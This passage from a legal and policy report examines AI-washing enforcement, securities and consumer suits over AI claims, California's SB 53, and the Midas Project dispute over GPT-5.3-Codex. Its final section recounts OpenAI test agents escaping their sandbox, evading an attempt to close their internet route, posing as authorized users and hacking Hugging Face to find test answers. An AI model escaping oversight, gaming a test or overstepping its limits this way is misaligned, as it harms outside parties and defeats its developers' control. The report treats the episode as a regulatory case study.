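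### Cases since late 2025

In February 2025 the SEC set up a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, whose responsibilities include fraud involving AI. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) reports that the unit is examining whether companies describe their AI accurately. But the later cases have mostly involved obscure businesses and fairly ordinary fraud.

On November 13, 2025, the SEC sued two supposed investment advisers, AI Financial Education Foundation and AI Investment Education Foundation, over false statements in their registration forms. Investment Executive's *Scammers use false SEC filings to dupe investors* describes complaints of this kind, filed in federal court in Colorado, about made-up addresses and audits by nonexistent accounting firms. The unit's chief, Laura D'Allaird, said the people behind the filings were exploiting interest in new technology.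 The SEC won both November cases by default, one in April 2026 (SEC, *AI Investment Education Foundation Ltd*, 2026) and the other in June (SEC, *AI Financial Education Foundation Ltd*, 2026).

GenesisAI, which settled with the SEC in August 2026, had raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors for an online marketplace for AI products. It projected revenue of up to $250 million by 2024 and claimed to have a waiting list of customers. In *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), the SEC alleged that there was no waiting list and that the marketplace was never commercially viable. The charge was negligence. The founder agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and to return $50,000 plus about $9,000 in interest.

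The SEC is bringing fewer cases of every kind. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes the agency's approach as "quality over quantity", with a focus on fraud and manipulation. Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) cites Bloomberg Law reporting that the SEC under Atkins has stepped back from pursuing AI washing, while investors continue to file their own lawsuits.

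### Private class actions

In a securities class action, one or more investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought the shares while a false statement inflated the price. Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, and Stanford Law School jointly count these suits.

| Period | New AI-related class actions |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 |
| 2025 | 16 |
| First half of 2026 | 15 |

AI cases made up about 12% of all new securities class actions in the first half of 2026. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026) measures the drop in each company's market value at the end of the period its suit covers, and AI cases accounted for 73% of the total drop. That share indicates that some of the defendants in AI cases are very large, but it doesn't measure how much investors will recover.

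The count also covers more than AI washing. Investors sued Oracle over its statements about spending on AI infrastructure, and the data-center company CoreWeave over its ability to meet demand. The suit against Apple is closer to the SEC's cases, because a pension fund alleges that the company promoted a smarter version of Siri, its voice assistant, before it had one that worked. The safe harbor may matter here because it applies to forecasts, such as a statement that Siri will gain a feature next year, but not to claims that the feature has already been built.

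Courts dismiss many of these suits because the statement was puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Keystone, a consulting firm, explains that judges usually treat broad, feel-good assertions as immaterial if nobody can readily prove them true or false. "Our AI is transformative" would probably count as puffery. But one court allowed a claim over a statement that an AI model had an advantage over "traditional FICO-based models", which use ordinary credit scores. The court found the advantage specific enough to verify, according to Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI’s Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies*.

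Even a specific statement is hard to challenge without inside information. GigaCloud, an online marketplace, said it used complex AI software to organize its logistics. The Daily Journal recounts that nine former employees helped investors show that the system involved manual calculations and at least 100 IT workers. The judge let the investors' claim about the software proceed and dismissed the part of the case about the company's marketplace activities.

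Of 65 AI-related securities class actions filed since 2022, only four have settled and 16 have been dismissed, according to *Securities Class Actions In 2026* (Velikova and Starykh, 2026). Dismissals make up 80% of the 20 resolved AI cases, compared with 58% of all standard securities class actions resolved in the first half of 2026. The gap may shrink, because dismissals come sooner than settlements and most of the AI cases are still pending.

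### Whether a false safety claim could be securities fraud

The SEC has already brought one similar case, against the Texas software company C-Hear in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Software Company, Ex-CEO Hit With SEC Investor Fraud Suit* (2026), the SEC alleges that C-Hear falsely told investors that third parties were testing its product and that the federal government had tried and failed to hack it. An AI developer might make very similar claims about a model.

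Much would depend on the wording. Courts would probably treat these three statements by a listed AI developer very differently:

| Statement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." | Puffery |
| "We believe the risk of a catastrophe is low." | Opinion |
| "An outside laboratory tested this model before we released it." | Fact |

If no laboratory tested the model, the last statement is false, and the developer's records would prove it. The opinion is harder to challenge. Under *Omnicare*, a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, an honest opinion is not false just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead investors if the company hides facts that undercut it, such as an internal test in which the model gave useful instructions for making a weapon. A developer's most important safety claims are usually opinions like this one, about events that have never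 happened.

Materiality may be the biggest obstacle, because a danger to the public may barely affect investors. Presto's false claims concerned the product it was relying on for growth, and the SEC could point to a stock analyst who would have wanted the truth before rating the shares. A claimant in a safety case would need similar evidence, for example that a bank bought the model only because of the supposed test, or that a regulator would probably have blocked the model without it. Such evidence should be easier to find against a company like Anthropic, which has a reputation for safety to lose.

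The claimant must also address the company's state of mind. Emails from worried safety researchers could show that managers knew the claim was false. The SEC could avoid the question by charging negligence, if the company was raising money at the time. Most courts don't let private investors sue under the provision that allows this charge, so investors would have to prove intent or recklessness under Rule 10b-5, and also show that the share price fell when the truth came out.

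It is harder to punish a company for understating a danger than for making up a test. Since *Macquarie*, investors suing under Rule 10b-5 must point to a statement that was misleading because it left out the danger. Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) and a presentation by the law firm DLA Piper (2026) list failure to disclose AI's risks or limitations as a kind of claim. But the risks in these suits tend to be commercial. Legal 500 groups the case against Sprinklr, a software company, with others that accuse companies of hiding the cost of switching to unproven AI tools.

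As of early December 2026, neither the SEC nor investors appear to have brought a securities case accusing a frontier developer of lying about the safety of its models. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI has no public shareholders, while SpaceX has had them only since June and Anthropic only since November.

### Consumer law and the Federal Trade Commission

State governments have instead made the accusation under consumer-protection law, which doesn't require an investor or a fall in the share price. On October 14, 2026, eight states, including Iowa and Arizona, sued OpenAI. They allege that it promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports that they also allege OpenAI misled users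 about the adequacy of its safety testing. OpenAI replied that it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them. Texas has sued on similar grounds, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

In November, four nonprofits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law, seeking a court order rather than damages. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without human control.

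The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), a practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The FTC has used this power against exaggerated claims about AI. The law firm Benesch cites a company that advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing it against human lawyers.

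The FTC judges whether a claim is material by its effect on customers rather than investors. A misleading description of a chatbot's risks is material if an honest one would have led a parent to keep a child off it, even if the company's profits are unaffected. However, the victim of a hack by someone else's AI agent has usually bought nothing from the developer and read none of its advertising. The FTC might have to call that harm "unfair" instead of "deceptive", which would mean judging the company's conduct more than its disclosures.

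The FTC can also demand information before it accuses anyone. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into companion chatbots under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows broad studies with no specific law-enforcement purpose. It questioned seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. SpaceX reported the inquiry in its prospectus.

On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed a wider investigation of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The FTC is also expected to examine the evaluation group METR.

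Two weeks later the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. They cover safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. With both incident records and marketing materials, officials could compare what each company told customers with what it knew. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, noted that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

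### Penalties, and the temptation to say less

The SEC's penalties for exaggerated AI claims have been small compared with the money at stake. This also happens outside AI, as in the case of Theranos, a blood-testing company whose machine could run only a few of the tests it advertised.

| Case | Money raised | Payments to the SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Presto | $65 million | None |
| GenesisAI | $5.3 million | About $109,000, from the founder |
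| Theranos (2018) | Over $700 million | $500,000, from the founder |

GenesisAI's founder will pay about 2% of what the company raised. If the SEC caught one in five companies that exaggerated as Delphia did and fined each one it caught $225,000, the average penalty across all the companies that exaggerated would be $45,000, which is less than many would spend on an advertising campaign.

Penalties can go beyond fines. Theranos's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, also gave up control of the company and accepted a ten-year ban from running a public one. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company that invented results for its AI product, was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Quinn Emanuel also cites the truck maker Nikola, which agreed to a $125 million penalty in 2021 after its founder, Trevor Milton, misled investors about its technology. But Milton received a presidential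 pardon in 2025 for the related criminal case.

For a company as large as Anthropic, investors' lawsuits are a bigger threat than SEC fines of this size. Under the stricter liability for a prospectus, damages could in theory reach billions of dollars, but the median settlement across all securities class actions was $18 million in the first half of 2026, or about 0.02% of the $81 billion Anthropic raised. Such cases took a median of 3.7 years to settle.

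A company can reduce even this risk by saying less. Investors lose little if it replaces a false claim that "our AI completes 95% of orders" with "our AI helps to take orders". Vagueness about safety is more harmful, but a developer that volunteers detailed test results gives opponents far more to check than a competitor that promises only to develop AI responsibly. Antifraud law on its own therefore rewards the vaguer company. Presto did become more specific, but only because the SEC was already investigating.

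A disclosure mandate can counteract this by preventing companies from staying silent. Law360's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026) cites New York's RAISE Act, which will require developers of frontier models to publish safety information from January 2027. Investors and officials can then compare those documents with what the company does. California's SB 53 already prohibits certain misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Developers can still fill a required document with statements too vague to be false, unless the law specifies what they must report.

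## California's SB 53 and the first complaint under it

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a plan for avoiding catastrophes and then follow it. The state does not write the plan or set a minimum standard for it, but the law limits how far a developer can protect itself by disclosing little.

### From a vetoed conduct rule to a disclosure mandate

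SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a conduct rule that the state legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have barred developers from releasing a very large model if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, and would have required them to have a way to shut such a model down. Newsom vetoed it partly because it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them for something risky. He then convened a group of experts, whose work became the California Report (Bommasani et al., June 2025).

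The report's principle was "trust but verify". Developers know the most about their own models and should disclose more of what they know, but outsiders also need ways to check those disclosures, such as independent evaluation and protection for employees who speak up.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, lost much of the verification on its way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, lists the concessions to opponents, which include these:

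| Provision | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue above which a developer is "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |

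The audits were probably the biggest loss, because an auditor could have compared what a developer published with what it did, and the final law assigns nobody to do this. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it.

Encode was one of three groups that sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed it, and several other business associations opposed it unless lawmakers made further changes. OpenAI also opposed it, but asked the state to strengthen it in August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it.

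Anthropic probably gave up little by supporting SB 53. The legislature noted in the law that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so Anthropic mainly gained some assurance that its competitors would have to keep doing so.

The California Senate's 37–0 vote for an earlier version of SB 53 is weak support for Ben-Shahar and Schneider's political objection to disclosure, because the legislature had first tried a stronger measure and Governor Newsom had blocked it. The objection better fits the removal of the audits, which lawmakers dropped to placate opponents before the bill reached him.

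Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### Who must comply, and what counts as a catastrophe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Later rounds of training count toward the total, so a company that used 7 × 10^25 operations to build a model and another 4 × 10^25 to refine it would come under the law, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

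Most of SB 53's duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A new company could therefore spend billions of investors' dollars on a frontier model and avoid those duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. It must also involve a frontier model doing at least one of the following:

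- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

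Unlike securities disclosure rules, SB 53 uses the term "material" without tying it to investors. In the earlier example, the law would cover the whole $50 billion of harm, not just the developer's $5 billion share, provided that the harm is property damage from a single incident of a listed kind.

The single-incident rule leaves out harm that accumulates one user at a time, such as the injuries to young ChatGPT users that several states allege in lawsuits against OpenAI. The second item on the list leaves out a cyberattack that a criminal directs step by step, because a human is overseeing the model.

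### What the public sees and what only the state sees

| Duty | Who must comply | Who receives the information | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | The public | Review yearly; publish material changes within 30 days |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | The public | By the time of release |
| Summaries of risk assessments for a new model | Large developers | The public | By the time of release |
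| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developers | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incidents that put lives at imminent risk | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

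The frontier AI framework must cover ten subjects. The central ones are the thresholds a developer uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards it applies once a model crosses one. The developer must also explain, among other things, how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The Assembly committee points out that the law sets no standard on any of these subjects, but requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. A developer that never uses outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

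A basic transparency report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses, and a way to contact the developer, but it contains little about danger. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may put all this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

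Developers must publish these reports only when they make a model available to others, so a company can use a new model internally for months without publishing one. During that time, only the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters, receives any information about the risk, in a summary written by the developer. The law does not empower the office to inspect the underlying tests.

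Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

**Critical safety incidents.** The law requires developers to report four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
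2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

In the first three kinds of incident, somebody has already been harmed. If spies stole a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The fourth kind can include a near miss, but only one that involves deception. That limit became important after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The mine-safety law, by contrast, required companies to report citations for hazards whether or not anyone had been hurt.

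Incident reports are also brief. Developers give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was being used internally. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though officials may share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report that combines the incidents without naming the companies.

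This secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of a break-in could help the next attacker. But it means customers and investors cannot use the reports to tell a careful developer from a careless one, and competitors cannot learn from one another's mistakes. Discouragingly, Tomar found that confidential reporting did little to cut greenhouse-gas emissions. Confidential reports under SB 53 will probably matter only if officials act on them.

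### Misleading statements, whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Unlike in a securities case, the state does not have to connect the statement to a sale of shares.

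A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An honest but careless claim can therefore still break the law. For example, a developer that announced "this model cannot help anyone make a weapon" after one afternoon of testing might sincerely believe the claim but would have trouble showing that it was reasonable.

Employee reports may be the best way under SB 53 to find out whether a developer's published document is true. A developer may not punish a "covered" employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of SB 53, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must update the employee every month on any investigation,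 and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter, except to anyone the employee has accused. This is the part of SB 53 that most resembles "information-forcing", because it gives directors bad news they could otherwise say they never heard.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and it does not mention reports to journalists. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

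SB 53 makes a retaliation lawsuit easier to win for the employees it covers. Devin Kim, the engineer suing xAI, lost his job before the law took effect. If a covered employee in his position sued today, he would first have to show that his report was probably a contributing factor in the firing. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway.

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The law does not define what counts as one violation, so it is unclear whether a developer that ignores its framework for 30 days has committed one violation or 30. At its October revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes. Smaller frontier developers have several duties under the law, but its penalty provision does not apply to them.

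Only the Attorney General, currently Rob Bonta, can sue for these penalties. This gives one elected official a lot of discretion, and California has a financial interest in the companies he polices. Venture capitalists invested $366 billion in the state's AI industry in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

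### Promises that a company writes for itself

A large developer must comply with its framework as well as publish it, so the framework is more than a disclosure. Suppose a developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test any model that could help make a biological weapon before the model is released. The state did not require that promise, but the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer's own assessment shows that a new model could help make such a weapon and the developer releases the model without the laboratory's test. He does not have to show that the model hurt anyone or that anyone relied on the promise.

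The developer writes the standard and the state penalizes violations of it, so lawmakers don't have to write a technical standard themselves. They would struggle to write one that stayed current for even a year.

Whether SB 53 is still a disclosure mandate is debatable. The case for calling it one is that developers keep control of their conduct, since they choose their own thresholds and safeguards and can change them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, says the law requires little more of a company than to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and not violate it.

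The argument that SB 53 imposes conduct rules is clearest when a company openly breaks a promise. Suppose the developer announces on release day that it skipped the laboratory test to save time. It has misled nobody, so it would not have violated a pure disclosure mandate, but it has violated SB 53. The law requires the company to carry out the test, which makes that requirement a conduct rule even if the company wrote it.

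How much that rule restrains the company depends on how easily it can change its promise. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The justification does not have to be good, and no one has to approve it. A developer might try to drop a promised test, release the model the next day and publish the change three weeks later. Bonta could reply that the published version binds the company until it publishes another, but no court has settled the point.

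SB 53 is therefore best understood as a disclosure mandate that contains a conduct rule, and the company decides how strict that rule is. The law prohibits a company from quietly ignoring a commitment but lets it abandon the commitment publicly.

That freedom may reward weak promises. Suppose two developers each release a dangerous model without an outside test. One had promised such a test for every dangerous model, while the other had promised to "consider external testing where appropriate". Only the first has clearly broken its framework, so a lawyer would advise either company to use the second wording in its next one.

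The effect may be limited. Most large developers had published fairly specific frameworks before the law existed, so any retreat to vaguer ones would be noticeable, and developers now have to explain such changes. Avoiding a penalty of at most $1 million is also not worth much embarrassment. The low cap therefore weakens both enforcement and the incentive to be vague. A company's lawyers might worry more that someone suing over an injury would cite the company's violation of its framework as evidence of carelessness, since SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact.

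The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from AI, found in 2026 that several companies had weakened their safety commitments. Companies may have become wary of making promises that could be enforced against them. Stiffer competition could also explain the change, as could models reaching thresholds that had been easy to set when models were far from them.

Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing commitments that SB 53 makes enforceable with commitments outside it, such as those on protecting children. The law is an unlikely cause if companies weakened both equally, but a more likely one if they mainly made the enforceable commitments less specific and did so around January 2026. The published justifications should help with this comparison, although companies will presumably not write that they wanted to avoid a penalty.

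### The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect and concerned how to interpret a company's own framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to receive a "high" rating for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The rating means the model might be able to facilitate significant harm through hacking, especially if someone automated it or used it at scale.

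*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from going rogue, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. The group argued that OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks.

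OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI had stated that the safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, so the safeguards were not required. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

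The dispute therefore involves two questions, what the framework requires and what the model can do:

| | The model lacks long-range autonomy | The model has long-range autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| High cybersecurity risk is enough (Midas Project) | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| Both conditions are necessary (OpenAI) | Safeguards not required | Safeguards required |

Without the safeguards, OpenAI complied only if it is right on both questions. On the first question, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them beforehand.

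On the second question, OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already had the world's top scores on benchmarks of how well AI completes tasks by itself. That makes it harder to accept a confident denial that the new model had the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant, though it doesn't prove that the model had it.

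OpenAI seems to have treated two similar uncertainties differently. It wrote in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the high threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied the high rating and the accompanying safeguards anyway. It also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but concluded that the model fell short of that threshold. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, the disputed safeguards would have been necessary even on its own reading. OpenAI could answer that its indirect tests for autonomy gave a clearer result.

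If the case reached a court, OpenAI's good faith might help it less than it expects. SB 53's exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements would probably protect its public claim that it was "confident" it had complied. But the exemption covers only statements, and failing to follow the framework is a separate violation. A judge could find OpenAI's interpretation sincere but wrong, and reduce the penalty because the violation was not severe.

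The court would also have to decide whether the sentence in the safety report explained the framework or changed it. If the sentence made a material change, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and a justification. If developers can resolve an ambiguity in their own favor on the day they release a model, they benefit more from an ambiguous framework than from a clear one. Courts often interpret unclear contract wording against the party that wrote it, partly to reduce this incentive, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks.

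The law may still have had some effect on OpenAI. Somebody at the company must have compared the release with the framework, noticed the problem and written a public explanation. Without that explanation, outsiders would have had more trouble seeing what OpenAI was relying on. But there is no sign that the comparison delayed the model or led OpenAI to add a safeguard.

### What the Attorney General has done since

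The Midas Project's complaint was an accusation rather than a lawsuit, because only the Attorney General can bring a case under SB 53. In February his office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, reports that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Questions such as whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy are hard to investigate without such people.

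His public actions against OpenAI have been about its later cybersecurity incidents. By the end of September he had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents and risks but does not mention SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

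On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI, making accusations that resemble the Midas Project's in one respect. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while failing to comply with its own internal policies. SB 53 addresses misleading statements about safety and broken commitments, but the suit's two claims rest on older law. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, and the other is for public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community.

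The available remedies may explain this. Outside its whistleblower rules, SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He can also challenge more conduct under unfair competition and nuisance law, which cover unsafe testing whether or not a framework mentions it.

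The older law can also cost defendants more, despite its smaller penalties per violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. With two named defendants, 200 violations would total $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for a single violation. If a court counted every Californian who read a misleading claim as a separate violation, the total could be far larger.

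SB 53 may still be relevant to the case. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices, which can include breaches of other statutes, and SB 53 states that its duties add to existing law without replacing it. A published framework would also be useful evidence of what OpenAI had promised.

Bonta's experience since the summer suggests that the required summaries and reports do not give the state enough information. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with mostly public material and redacted descriptions of a few incidents, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office. The spokesperson also said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every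 major AI developer has identified.

As of early December 2026, Bonta appears to have taken no public action on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. Other developers therefore don't know whether they may resolve ambiguities in their own frameworks the way OpenAI did. SB 53 gives the Midas Project no right to take the question to court.

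## The Hugging Face hack as a test of incident reporting

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's SB 53 had been in force for six months. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it defines them so narrowly that OpenAI probably had no duty to report this one.

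### What happened, and who announced it

OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) said it had turned off some of the usual safeguards so the test would show the models' full abilities. The models ran as agents, which carry out many steps without human direction, and were supposed to stay in an isolated environment with no direct internet access. They found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke in to look for them.

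Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The only customer content it found they had accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with this kind of test. The cheating did not even raise the models' scores. Most of the agents already had the answers that OpenAI would check, and many kept going because they wrongly believed they needed more, as the company explained in a fuller account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). That account also supplies most of these dates:

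| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, but the leaders handling it do not grasp what the agents have been doing |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access after OpenAI closes an earlier route |
| July 9–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
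| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

The public first heard about the hack from Hugging Face, the victim. The company could tell that an AI agent had broken in but not which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

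Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The California Department of Justice says in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August account, OpenAI credits its own monitoring with the discovery. The difference matters because the deadline in an incident-reporting law usually runs from discovery, and a company that monitors its models poorly discovers fewer incidents.

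### SB 53's definition, applied to the facts

SB 53's reporting duty covers unreleased models, so it did not matter that the main model involved was an internal research prototype. The obstacle was the definition of a critical safety incident.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Facts of the hack | Report due? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or injury | Nobody was hurt | No |
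| Harm from a catastrophic risk | An autonomous cyberattack, but with far too little damage | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but nobody was hurt | No |
| Deception of the developer that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke it | Open to argument | Probably not |

The hack comes close to the second kind in every respect except scale. It was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and the models evaded their developer's control. SB 53 lists both as dangerous conduct. But access to five datasets is far below the law's threshold of mass casualties or $1 billion in property damage.

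KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It omits the fourth kind of reportable incident, deception, which requires no injury and is the basis for California's best argument.

The state would first have to show that the models deceived OpenAI. The models communicated through channels they were not supposed to have and posed as authorized users of OpenAI's systems. The company could answer that the models deceived software, not the people supervising them.

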